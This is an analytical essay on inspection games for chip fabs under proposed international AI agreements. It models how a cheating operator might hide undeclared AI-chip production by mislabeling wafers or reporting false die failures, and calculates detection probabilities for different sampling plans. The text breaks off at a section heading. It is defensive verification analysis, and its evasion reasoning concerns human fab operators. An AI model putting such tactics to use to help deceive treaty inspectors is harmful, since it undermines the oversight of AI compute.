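# Inspection games and mislabeled wafers: how a cheating chip fab would hide undeclared production, and what detection probability deters it

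## What a fab declares, what an inspector can check, and how the game is set up

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector, who checks whether a rule is being followed, and an inspected party, who may gain by breaking it. The inspector has too little time or money to check everything, so the inspected party hides any violation where a check is least likely. Researchers built such models for arms control and for nuclear safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to ensure that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

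A chip factory, or fab, could be the setting for the same kind of game. Training a large AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few fabs can make the most advanced ones, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would put inspectors inside those fabs. A state that wanted forbidden chips could make them on a declared production line, among the permitted output, and record them as something else, so it would not necessarily need a secret plant. The questions are whether such a state does better by concentrating the undeclared production in a few places or spreading it thinly, and how likely detection must be to deter it from cheating. Nobody appears to have published an inspection game of a fab, so any figures for one, including those in the example further down, are illustrative and rest on assumptions.

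### Wafers, dies, lots and labels

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are 300 millimetres across in modern plants. Each wafer holds many copies of one circuit. A die is one of these copies before a saw cuts it from the wafer and a packaging plant mounts it for use. Wafers travel between machines in lots, groups that share a carrier, which usually has room for 25. The circuit is built up in layers. For each patterned layer, a lithography machine projects the layer's design from a plate called a mask onto a small field of the wafer, then moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until it has covered the disc. An advanced chip takes dozens of masks. A product's recipe is its sequence of steps and machine settings.

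The fab's production records give each lot a number and each wafer a number within its lot. Each die can also carry an electronic chip ID, an industry-standard identifier that typically encodes its lot, wafer number and position on the wafer, as the blogger nacicankaya describes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. (TSMC is the Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates most advanced AI chips.) The fab burns the identifier into one-time fuses when it tests the wafer, before the dies leave for packaging. An inspector can read it through the test pins on a circuit board without opening the chip's package. A forger would have to strip the package and rebuild part of the circuit to change the identifier to a chosen value.

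The fab writes the identifier, though, so an intact fuse proves only that the die still carries what the operator wrote, whether or not it was true. nacicankaya infers, rather than knows, that TSMC keeps an archive of these identifiers, and proposes that the company publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it so that any later change would be detectable. The post considers the objection that the archive might be false from the start, but calls it "somewhat contrived" because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments really wanted them. That reply seems fair for chips that already exist. Once an agreement limits production, however, a fab has a motive to make secret chips from the first day, and an inspector should expect false first entries.

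### How finely an operator can mix

A mislabeled wafer carries undeclared dies, but the operator records it as a permitted product, scrap or test material. The operator is the party who runs the fab, and may cheat alone or on a state's orders. Scrap and test wafers belong in the definition because every fab has some and nobody expects usable dies from them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), addresses a similar gap at data centres. Its draft treaty counts broken or surplus AI chips as working chips until the treaty's technical body has arranged a certificate of destruction. A fab agreement could treat scrapped wafers the same way. A label can also be false about the customer, as with the chips that TSMC made under a false customer's name, and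 the fab may not know it.

A mask prints the same pattern in every field, so a wafer normally holds only one product, and dies of a forbidden design will usually come in whole wafers. An operator could try to put forbidden and permitted dies side by side on one mask, as designers do with small circuits for prototypes, but a large AI die nearly fills the field by itself. A machine could in principle change masks halfway through a wafer, but the operator would have to do this at dozens of layers, which would be slow and would leave traces in the machine logs each time.

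Lots are a less strict limit. The wafers in a lot normally share one recipe, so the least conspicuous way to make 25 forbidden wafers is to run them as one lot under a false product name. Engineers do split lots for experiments, and an operator could run one forbidden wafer alongside 24 permitted ones. But that wafer would need its own masks at many layers, and a hundred such lots in a month would disrupt the plant. Spread hiding, which places the undeclared dies in many lots or wafers, is therefore harder to carry out than concentrated hiding, which places them in few, even before any inspector arrives.

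If the agreement caps the number of chips instead of banning a design, the undeclared dies are identical to the declared ones and no wafer needs a different mask. Some dies on most wafers fail the electrical test, so an operator can report a few extra failures in every lot and divert that many good dies.

### What the proposals ask inspectors to do

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspection of fabs among its measures, and says inspectors might verify, for example, that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips or that it makes only authorised designs.

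Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe inspection methods in more detail in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. An inspector who finds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes, knows that the plant can produce the latest generation of chips. The inspector can then estimate the maximum number of chips from the floor area and the number of lithography machines. These checks would catch an operator who understated the plant's capacity, but not one who mislabeled wafers, because a mislabeled wafer passes through the same machines as the others. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors sample chips, possibly midway through production, to see whether the chips contain the control mechanisms that an agreement requires. They do not say how large the sample should be or how to draw it. The only evasion technique they list for fab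 inspections is concealing unauthorised manufacturing capabilities, which does not include lying about the output of a declared line.

Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and they want both physical inspections and continuous monitoring there. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, thinks it may be relatively straightforward to establish the world total of these chips by monitoring production lines at high-end fabs. The small number of plants makes it easier to know where to look, but it does little to help an inspector inside the right plant choose which of ten thousand wafers to check.

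The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an article on production, which would require monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant where monitoring was not feasible would have to stop making AI chips. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that is not yet written. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant. They concede that chips are harder to inspect, because a chip's outward characteristics do not show what it can do. Elsewhere in their commentary, they argue that AI chips are easy to distinguish from other chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both claims can be right at different stages, because the memory joins the logic die only at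 packaging. An inspector looking at a bare wafer has to go by the size and layout of the dies.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains why inspectors would struggle to verify finished advanced chips, though it leaves the chip supply chain largely to other work. No known technique can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip, and there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Fabs and chip designers would also fight any inspection that put their trade secrets at risk. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection during fabrication. It recommends layered checks, strictest for the most critical chips, with neutral third parties as verifiers.

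These are serious obstacles to showing that a chip contains no hidden flaw, but catching a mislabeled wafer depends mostly on telling an AI accelerator from a phone processor, which is much easier. Harack and colleagues say that random inspection can constrain a cheater who must tamper with a broad array of hardware, but offers no protection where a single doctored chip would be enough. Undeclared production on a useful scale needs thousands of dies, so a random sample could include some of them.

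None of these proposals appears to specify how many wafers or lots an inspector should sample at a fab, or how likely that sample would be to reveal cheating. Work on related problems comes closer. For data centres, Harack and colleagues cite Shavit's calculations of how many inspectors are needed to have a given chance of catching a violation in a given stock of hardware. For exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checking the serial numbers of a random sample, and adds that inspectors need a record of which chips should be there to confirm that the right ones are present. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors open randomly chosen chips or racks to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

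Nuclear safeguards set explicit goals for the chance of detection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA lowers those goals for some states once it has concluded with confidence that they have no undeclared nuclear facilities. It then inspects those states less often and analyses fewer samples. Baker also notes that centrifuges enriching uranium to weapons grade scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance. AI has no obvious counterpart, so a fab inspector has to rely more on the accounts.

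Inspectors could in theory watch everything instead of sampling. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run at the fab and follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate. The method was expensive and open to abuse.

### Two players, three outcomes

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, date the first phase of research on inspection games to roughly 1961 to 1968, when researchers studied how to inspect a ban on nuclear tests and paid little attention to measurement error. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then turned the field toward accounting for nuclear material, where every measurement has some error, so researchers added statistics to their models. After 1985, treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical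 weapons, along with perceived failures of safeguards in Iraq and North Korea, brought the politics of verification into the analysis. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. A fab inspection most closely resembles nuclear material accounting, because in both an inspector checks a declared quantity against a sample and suspects that the two may not match.

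In the fab version, the players are the operator and the inspector, the body that checks the operator's declarations by sampling. The operator decides whether to cheat and, if so, where to put the undeclared dies and how many to put in each place. The inspector decides how many items to check, which ones, and how closely. The game can end in compliance, detected cheating, or undetected cheating. The operator prefers undetected cheating to compliance, and compliance to detected cheating. No inspection could deter an operator who ranked detected cheating above compliance. The inspector prefers compliance even to detected cheating, since the inspection exists to prevent violations.

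The detection probability is the chance that an inspection exposes a violation that has taken place. This requires the sample to include a falsified item and the check to reveal that it is false. The identification probability is the chance that a check reveals this once the inspector has selected a falsified item. The deterrence threshold is the detection probability above which the operator expects to lose by cheating, and it depends on the gain from cheating undetected and the penalty for being caught. The false alarm probability is the chance that an inspection signals a violation when there is none. The simplest starting assumption is that it is zero.

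Once an operator has decided to cheat, the operator wants the detection probability to be as low as possible and the inspector wants it to be as high as possible. In the smallest case, there are two lots, A and B, one of them false, and the inspector has time to check only one. If the inspector always opens A, the operator will always falsify B and never be caught. If the inspector opens A with probability 0.7, the operator will still falsify B, and the detection probability is 0.3. If the inspector opens each lot with probability 0.5, the detection probability is 0.5 whichever lot is false. The operator has the same reason to choose evenly, because an inspector can catch an operator who falsifies A with probability 0.7 70 percent of the time by opening A. When both choose evenly, the detection probability is one half, and neither can improve on it by changing strategy alone.

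Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium, and they call a strategy that leaves the choice to chance a randomised, or mixed, strategy. An inspector samples at random to keep the operator from predicting the sample, rather than to make it resemble the population, as a pollster does.

The argument assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and sees the real item, which can't be taken for granted. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that one of them impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during an on-site inspection.

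### The running example

Suppose a fab declares one month's output of 400 lots, each of 25 wafers, and each wafer holds 60 large dies. The operator wants 6,000 undeclared dies, which would fill 100 wafers, or 4 lots.

| Unit | Month's output | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Lots | 400 | 4 |
| Wafers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Dies | 600,000 | 6,000 |

The violation is one percent of output in any of these units. If the operator instead underreported the die count, it would hide 15 dies from each lot of 1,500.

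The lot size of 25 wafers matches the usual carrier. The 60 dies per wafer are an assumption, but a reasonable one. A common approximation for the number of whole dies of area S on a wafer of diameter d is πd²/4S − πd/√(2S), where the second term allows for dies cut off by the round edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 800-square-millimetre die, which is close to the largest that current lithography machines can print in one exposure, the formula gives about 65. The example also assumes that every die works. If half of them failed, the operator would need 200 wafers, or 8 lots, to get 6,000 working dies, and would be easier to catch.

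The monthly output is a round number that doesn't describe any particular plant. Large leading-edge sites process several times as many wafers, so the same 6,000 dies would be a smaller share of their output, such as 0.2 percent at 50,000 wafers a month.

The 6,000 dies are the goal quantity, the amount of undeclared production that the inspections are designed to detect. That figure is an assumption too, but the draft by Scher and colleagues gives a sense of its scale. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If each undeclared die yielded one chip of that power, there would be 375 times as many chips, and at the same efficiency they would reach that total in about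 two days.

Other states also couldn't count on finding the chips later. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that it is unclear whether they could locate one of 1,000. A hoard of 6,000 falls between the two. The dies would still need memory and packaging before anyone could use them, and inspectors at those stages would have another chance to notice. The example excludes that chance in order to isolate the effect of the fab inspection.

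## Hiding wafers from a random sample when every check is reliable

Suppose the inspector has time to check 200 of the month's 10,000 wafers, and the operator has mislabeled 100 of them. Depending on how the inspector picks the 200, the detection probability can be as low as 8 percent or as high as 94. To isolate the effect of the picking, assume for now that every check is reliable. An inspector who selects a mislabeled wafer always recognises it, and an honest wafer never raises an alarm. (Real checks miss some falsified wafers, which gives the operator other options.)

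### The chance that a sample misses everything

Let N be the number of wafers, r the number the operator has falsified and n the number the inspector checks. Write C(N, n) for the number of different samples of n wafers that the inspector could draw from N. A sample misses the violation only if it consists entirely of honest wafers. There are N − r of those, so C(N − r, n) samples miss. If every sample is equally likely, then

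detection probability = 1 − C(N − r, n)/C(N, n).

With N = 10,000, r = 100 and n = 200, this is 86.9 percent.

The chance of missing every falsified wafer can also be calculated one wafer at a time. The first escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N, which is 0.98 here. If it escapes, it occupies one of the unchecked places, so the second escapes with the slightly lower probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying r factors of this kind gives the exact chance of a miss. Treating every factor as equal to the first gives an approximate detection probability of 1 − (1 − n/N)^r. In the example that is 1 − 0.98^100, or 86.7 percent. The approximation is slightly too low, so an inspector who relies on it has a slightly better chance of detecting the falsification than planned.

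The formula does not depend on how the falsified wafers are distributed among lots. If the inspector numbers all 10,000 wafers and draws 200 at random, any set of 100 wafers has the same chance of being missed, whether they fill 4 lots or are spread one per lot across 100 lots. The operator can lower the detection probability only by falsifying fewer wafers.

Nuclear inspectors have used this reasoning for decades. In a technical manual on safeguards statistics, the IAEA (1982) derives its sample sizes from the same formula and solves the approximation for the n that gives a chosen chance of a miss. In one example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium each. To have at most a 5 percent chance of missing the loss of 1,500 kilograms, or 75 containers' worth, the inspector has to check 470 containers. Los Alamos National Laboratory's presentation *IAEA Sampling Plan*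 covers the method for "item" facilities, where the material comes in countable units, as it does in a fab.

At the fab, the inspector must check 296 wafers by the IAEA's simple formula, or 294 by the exact one, to keep the chance of a miss to 5 percent. In the simple formula, the share of wafers to check depends only on r, the number of falsified wafers, and here it is about 3 percent. If a plant that makes 50,000 wafers a month hid the same 100 among them, the inspector would still have to check about 3 percent, or 1,476 wafers. A large fab therefore costs much more to inspect to the same standard, even though the number of hidden wafers is the same.

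The formula also treats all items as equally useful to a cheater. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that nuclear material generally departs from this to some extent, and work out how to adjust the samples when items differ in weight. Wafers differ in how many working dies they yield. If the operator could tell in advance which wafers would yield 70 dies instead of 60, he would need only 86 of the better wafers to get the 6,000 dies, and the detection probability would fall from 86.9 to 82.5 percent. An inspector should therefore base the sample size on the best wafers the plant can make rather than the average.

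The operator might also look for a label that attracts less attention, such as scrap. The IAEA considers the equivalent problem of a diverter who splits the 1,500 kilograms among seven kinds of material. The inspector makes the sample for each kind just large enough to catch the diversion if all of it came from that kind. When only part of it did, the chance of missing that part can be high, but the diverter escapes only if every sample misses, so these chances multiply. For three different ways of splitting the material, the overall chance of a miss is between 4.3 and 4.9 percent, close to the planned 5 percent.

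In the fab, the equivalent is checking the same share of wafers under every label. Suppose the month's records list 9,000 product wafers, 700 test wafers and 300 scrapped ones, and the inspector checks 2 percent of each group: 180, 14 and 6. An operator who hides all 100 mislabeled wafers in the scrap faces only 6 checks, but a third of the wafers listed as scrap are then mislabeled, and the detection probability is 91.4 percent. The operator would have been less likely to be caught by hiding none of them in the scrap. This protection disappears if the inspector skips the scrap because nobody expects to find anything there.

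### When the inspector draws by lots

Numbering every wafer and pulling 200 of them from all over the plant is a nuisance. The wafers travel in lots, and an inspector might find it more natural to open a few lots and check everything inside. Alternatively, the inspector might take one wafer from each of many lots. In all three of the following plans, the inspector checks 200 wafers:

- 8 whole lots, chosen at random from the 400.
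- One randomly chosen wafer from each of 200 randomly chosen lots.
- 200 single wafers, drawn at random without regard to lots.

The operator can either fill 4 lots with mislabeled wafers or put one in each of 100 lots. Suppose the inspector opens 8 whole lots, chosen at random from 400. If the operator filled 4 lots, the formula applies with lots in place of wafers, and the inspector finds at least one of the 4 with probability 1 − C(396, 8)/C(400, 8), or 7.8 percent. If the operator used 100 lots, a quarter of all lots contain a mislabeled wafer, and the inspector finds at least one of those lots with probability 90.2 percent.

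Taking one wafer from each of 200 lots, half of the total, has the opposite effect. If the operator fills 4 lots with mislabeled wafers, the inspector detects the cheating by sampling any of those lots, which happens with probability 93.8 percent. If each mislabeled wafer is in a different lot, the inspector can sample an affected lot and still draw one of its 24 correctly labeled wafers, so the detection probability is only 86.8 percent.

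| How the inspector draws 200 wafers | Detection if 4 lots are full | Detection if 100 lots have one each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 whole lots | 7.8% | 90.2% |
| One wafer from each of 200 lots | 93.8% | 86.8% |
| 200 single wafers | 86.9% | 86.9% |

Whether a cheater should concentrate mislabeled wafers in a few lots or spread them across many depends on how the inspector samples. Concentrating them is much better for the cheater if the inspector draws whole lots, but spreading them is better by 7 percentage points if the inspector draws one wafer per lot.

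### Why clumps help the operator

Every wafer has the same 2 percent chance of being in the sample under all three plans. When whole lots are sampled, this is the chance that the wafer's lot is among the 8 chosen. When one wafer is taken per lot, it is the one-half chance that the lot is chosen times the 1 in 25 chance that the wafer is chosen from it. Since 100 wafers are mislabeled, the sample contains on average 2 of them in every cell of the table. The number of checks is also the same throughout, yet the detection probability ranges from 8 to 94 percent.

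The explanation is a simple identity. Imagine the inspector repeating the same month's inspection many times. All the hits come from the inspections that find something, so the average number of hits over all inspections equals the share that succeed multiplied by the average number of hits in a success. Rearranged, this says:

detection probability = expected number of falsified wafers in the sample ÷ expected number given that there is at least one.

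The numerator is always 2. When the inspector opens whole lots and the operator has filled 4 of them, a successful inspection usually finds 25 mislabeled wafers and occasionally 50 or more, for an average of 25.7. The detection probability is therefore 2 divided by 25.7, or 7.8 percent. When the inspector draws single wafers, a successful inspection finds 2.30 on average, which raises the probability to 86.9 percent. When the inspector draws one wafer per lot and the operator has filled whole lots, the average is only 2.13, so the inspector catches the operator most often in this case.

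The first mislabeled wafer found exposes the violation, so the inspector learns little more by checking the other 24 in its lot. The operator therefore benefits when the mislabeled wafers in a sample are clustered. To limit this advantage, the inspector should sample wafers that are unlikely to be mislabeled together.

None of this would matter if the inspector wanted only to find as many mislabeled wafers as possible. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies a defender who places detectors in a network, such as a city's gas pipes, to maximise the expected number of attacks detected when someone attacks several points at once. By that measure, all six cells of the table score 2. *Alignment Games* (Lopes Gerum and Lidbetter, 2025) also adds up hits and misses, and penalises the searcher both for looking where nothing is hidden and for failing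 to look where something is. In one version the hiding place is an arc of a circle. If the arc covers 1 percent of the circle, the searcher should search everything when the penalty for missing a stretch is at least 99 times the penalty for searching it needlessly, and otherwise should search nothing. An additive score may suit gas leaks, which a utility has to repair one by one, but it fits a treaty violation poorly because one proven false wafer is already a serious matter.

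### Dies on a wafer

The same reasoning applies to dies. Suppose the inspector has time to test 180 individual dies. That is enough to test all 60 dies on 3 wafers, or one die on each of 180 wafers. Either way, 1 percent of the 600,000 dies are undeclared, so the inspector expects to find 1.8 undeclared dies on average.

If the agreement bans a design, the undeclared dies fill whole wafers, so once the inspector has tested one die on a wafer, testing the other 59 adds almost no information. Testing every die on 3 wafers has a 3.0 percent chance of exposing the undeclared dies, while using the same 180 tests on one die from each of 180 wafers has an 83.9 percent chance.

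If the agreement caps the number of chips, the operator can spread the violation over many more wafers, for instance by recording one good die as a failure on each of 6,000 wafers. Checking every die on 3 wafers then exposes the violation with probability 93.6 percent, while checking one die on each of 180 wafers exposes it with probability 83.6 percent. As with lots, checking one item from each sampled group gives a detection probability that varies little with the operator's plan, whereas checking complete groups works very well if the violation is spread over many groups but very badly if it is concentrated in a few.

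### The operator's best reply and the equilibrium

An inspector who does not know how the operator will arrange the mislabeled wafers can compare each draw by its worst case. If the inspector draws 8 whole lots, the operator does best to put the mislabeled wafers in as few lots as possible. The minimum is four, so this draw guarantees a detection probability of only 7.8 percent. If the inspector draws one wafer from each of 200 lots, the operator does best to spread the mislabeled wafers as evenly as possible, and the guarantee is 86.8 percent. If the inspector draws 200 single wafers, the arrangement makes no difference, and the guarantee is 86.9 percent.

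No other way of drawing 200 wafers can guarantee a better chance of detection than random sampling, because the operator can scatter the 100 mislabeled wafers at random over all 10,000 positions. Every sample of 200, even one made up of 8 whole lots, then has the same 86.9 percent chance of containing at least one mislabeled wafer. Drawing at random guarantees the inspector that same chance wherever the operator hides the wafers. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so random drawing and random hiding form an equilibrium. Whether an 86.9 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the operator depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose.

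Both sides have to randomise, as in the game with two lots, because each could exploit a habit of the other. Csóka (2015), in *Limit theory of discrete mathematics problems*, observes that in a related hiding game either player can shuffle the hiding places at random before choosing among them. Once one player has done so, it makes no difference whether the other does. An inspector who samples truly at random is therefore fully protected without any intelligence about the operator's habits. Dahan and colleagues prove that in their network, if the attacker can spread the attacks widely, then in any equilibrium both sides randomise and the defender watches every component with positive probability. A fab inspector likewise can't safely exempt any lot, whether for convenience or as a courtesy to an important customer.

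The inspector also has to draw the sample after the operator has committed to the records, and the operator must not be able to influence or predict the draw. The IAEA manual includes instructions for drawing a sample with a table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. In a fab, the random numbers should probably come from the inspector's own device, not the plant's scheduling software.

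The equilibrium assumes that the operator can put a mislabeled wafer anywhere. Scattering 100 wafers at random over the month's output would spread them across about 89 lots, each of which would need extra mask changes at many layers. If the operator could run only whole forbidden lots, an inspector who checked one wafer from each of 200 lots would detect the violation with probability 93.8 percent, and the chance of a miss would fall from 13.1 percent under single-wafer sampling to 6.2 percent. Checking one wafer from each of 397 lots would make detection certain, because only 396 lots would be free of mislabeled wafers.

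A moderate amount of mixing gives the operator most of the benefit. If the inspector checks one wafer from each of 200 lots, putting ten mislabeled wafers in each of 10 lots lowers the detection probability from 93.8 to 89.3 percent, and putting five in each of 20 lots lowers it to 87.9 percent. Using 100 lots lowers it by only one more percentage point. An operator who finds mixing troublesome would probably stop at 10 or 20 lots.

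These figures support drawing one wafer per lot. Its worst case is less than a tenth of a percentage point lower than that of single-wafer sampling, but it does up to 7 points better against an operator who can't or won't mix.

### What if opening a lot is expensive?

The comparison so far is based only on the number of wafers checked. To check a wafer, an inspector must find its lot, take the carrier out of the production flow, open it in clean conditions and compare the wafer's number with the records. Once the carrier is open, checking a second wafer from it takes very little extra work. An inspector with limited resources might therefore prefer to open few lots and check them thoroughly.

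The IAEA manual does not answer this objection. It allows the cost of a check to differ between kinds of material and finds that cost does not affect the sample sizes once the inspector has fixed the goal quantity and the acceptable chance of a miss. But its calculation assumes that each item costs the same to check however many of its neighbours the inspector has already checked. It therefore does not cover a fee for opening a lot, which is shared by all the wafers inside.

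Suppose that opening a lot costs as much as checking ten wafers, and that the inspector's budget is equivalent to 2,200 wafer checks. Opening a lot and checking one wafer then costs the equivalent of 11 checks, so the inspector can check one wafer from each of 200 lots. The same budget could pay for several other plans. A plan's guaranteed detection is the probability that it catches the operator when the mislabeled wafers are arranged to make detection least likely.

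| Plan | Lots opened | Wafers checked | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lots | 62 | 1,550 | 49.2% |
| Five wafers per lot | 146 | 730 | 83.9% |
| Two wafers per lot | 183 | 366 | 91.4% |
| One wafer per lot | 200 | 200 | 86.8% |
| Single wafers at random | about 194 | 261 | 93.0% |

The objection is partly right. With an opening fee, checking two wafers per lot is better than checking one, because the second adds no opening fee and makes it harder for an operator to hide undeclared wafers by spreading them across lots. Single-wafer sampling benefits in the same way, since some lots happen to supply two or three wafers for one fee. But checking whole lots is still by far the worst choice. Although the inspector checks nearly eight times as many wafers as with one per lot, an operator who fills 4 lots with undeclared wafers escapes detection about half the time.

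In the extreme case, all the inspection effort goes into opening lots, and the inspector can open only 8. The inspector might as well check every wafer inside, but this raises the guaranteed detection probability only from 7.7 percent, with one wafer checked per lot, to 7.8 percent, with all 200 checked. The number of lots opened sets the limit, because an operator who fills entire lots with mislabeled wafers is equally likely to be caught whether the inspector checks one wafer from each opened lot or all of them.

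If opening wafer carriers for inspection is too burdensome, inspectors could check wafers at the processing machines, which take them out of their carriers anyway. An inspector stationed at one machine could look at one wafer from each passing lot without interrupting production. But a fab might not accept an inspector there, because chip companies guard their processes closely.

### Search games with several hidden objects

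Mathematicians have studied a more abstract version of the operator's choice, called a search game, in which a hider puts something in one of several places and a searcher with limited effort looks for it. Most of this research involves a single hidden object, but *Disperse or unite?* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2010) introduced a game with a group of hiders who cannot move, to understand when attackers should disperse and when they should unite.

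Later work shows that the choice between hiding objects together and hiding them apart can change back and forth as the searcher's effort increases. Csóka and Lidbetter (2015), in *The solution to an open problem for a caching game*, consider a hider who buries two objects in four possible places. The hider can dig a total depth of 1, so two separate holes must be shallower than a single hole. The searcher can dig a total depth h and wins only by finding both objects. If h is between 11/6 and 2, the hider should bury both objects at the bottom of one hole chosen at random, and the searcher wins a quarter of the time. If h is between 11/5 and 7/3, the hider should use separate places with probability 0.6 and the same place with probability 0.4, and the searcher wins 9 times in 20. According to Csóka, once h reaches 7/3 the hider should put both objects in one hole again.

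*Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017) studies a game without digging. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, finding at most one ball per opening, until all the balls are found. The hider wants this to take as long as possible. If every opening takes equally long, the hider should make every way of dividing the balls between the boxes equally likely. With two balls and two boxes there are three ways: both in the first, both in the second, or one in each. The balls are therefore together with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the hider tossed a coin for each ball. The searcher needs 8/3 openings on average.

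The same even choice appears in Pálvölgyi's *All or Nothing Caching Games with Bounded Queries* (2017). The searcher opens k of n boxes in each round and must find one of d treasures every time. A hider who chooses evenly among all the ways to divide the treasures among the boxes limits the searcher's chance of success to at most k^d/C(n + d − 1, d). In *Caching and Accumulation Games* (2023), Zólomy, Jánosik and colleagues credit Pálvölgyi with proving that the searcher can achieve exactly this bound when there are enough boxes.

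These results do not carry over directly to the fab, because the searcher in all of them has to find everything, while a fab inspector needs to find only one mislabeled wafer. An inspector who opens 8 lots at random finds at least one of 4 false lots with probability 7.8 percent, but finds all 4 with a probability of about 1 in 15 million. Csóka defines the digging game more generally, for a searcher who needs to find a given number of the hidden objects, and for the inspector that number is one. This case is easy when the inspector simply opens boxes. A searcher who opens k of n boxes at random finds something with probability k/n if everything is in one box, and with a higher probability if it is in several. The hider should therefore put everything in one box, just as the operator should concentrate the mislabeled wafers when the inspector opens whole lots.

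The fab problem most closely resembles the accumulation game, in which the hider divides gold among n boxes and the searcher opens k of them at once. The searcher wins if those boxes contain at least a certain amount in total. Zólomy and colleagues give a short proof that when k divides n exactly, the hider should either put all the gold in one box or spread it evenly over all of them. Spreading it evenly is best if any k boxes would then hold too little for the searcher to win. Otherwise the hider should use one box, and the searcher wins with probability k/n.

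In the running example, if an operator hides 15 undeclared dies in each of the 400 lots, an inspector who opens 8 lots will find 120. If discrepancies of up to 120 dies counted as innocent under the agreement, the operator would never be caught. If 120 were enough to prove a violation, spreading the dies evenly would always fail, and the operator would do better to concentrate them. Putting them all in one lot would reduce the detection probability to 2 percent, but a lot holds only 1,500 dies, so the operator would need 4 lots and would face a probability of 7.8 percent. Changing the amount of evidence the inspector needs can therefore reverse the operator's choice, just as changing the sampling method can.

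When k does not divide n, the hider's best plan can be to use several boxes but not all of them. In an example adapted from Zólomy and colleagues, the hider divides 2.5 units of gold among five boxes, and the searcher opens two and wins by finding at least 1 unit. Putting everything in one box works for the hider 60 percent of the time. Spreading it equally over all five never works, because any two boxes then hold exactly 1 unit. Dividing it equally among three works 70 percent of the time, because the searcher must open two of those three to win, and only 3 of the 10 possible pairs qualify. William Ruckle, who studied these games from the 1980s, conjectured that dividing the gold equally among some number of boxes is always best. Nobody has proved this in general. Csóka thinks it is true but only "accidentally" so, and doubts that it has a simple proof.

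## Hiding just below what an imperfect check can see

An inspector who selects a mislabeled wafer may still fail to recognise it. Most checks miss small falsifications more often than large ones, so the operator can also make each wafer's falsification small enough that the check will probably miss it.

Putting fewer undeclared dies on each wafer lowers the identification probability, the chance of recognising a falsified wafer once it is selected. But the operator then has to falsify more wafers to reach the same total, so a random sample is more likely to include some of them. The operator looks for the number of undeclared dies per wafer that gives the lowest overall detection probability, and that number need not be at either extreme.

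### Gross, partial and bias defects

Nuclear inspectors divide falsified items into three classes by how much nuclear material is missing. *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) describes a gross defect as an item missing all or nearly all of its material, a partial defect as one missing part of it, and a bias defect as one missing only a small amount. An instrument that can recognise a bias defect can also recognise the other two, but it usually takes longer to use, so inspectors check many items crudely and a few precisely.

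The IAEA generally calculates the identification probability from measurement error. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, set out the method. The inspector raises an alarm if the measured content of an item is more than three standard deviations below the declared content. Let δ be the standard deviation of the measurement as a fraction of the content, and d the fraction that the cheater has removed. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution,

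identification probability = 1 − Φ((3δ − d)/((1 − d)δ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations above its average. The factor 1 − d appears because the error is proportional to what the item still contains.

If δ is 5 percent, the alarm threshold is 15 percent below the declared content. A cheater who removes 10 percent of an item faces an identification probability of 13 percent, one who removes 15 percent faces 50 percent, and one who removes 20 percent faces 89 percent. An item with nothing removed sets off the alarm about once in 740 measurements.

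If each check misses a falsified item with probability β, and the errors are independent, the inspector misses all i falsified items in the sample with probability β^i. So even with only a 13 percent chance of recognising each slightly falsified item, an inspector with seven of them in the sample recognises at least one more than 60 percent of the time. The chance can be lower if the errors share a cause. For example, an instrument that reads too high all day could make the inspector miss all seven.

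### Twenty-eight pins from fourteen assemblies

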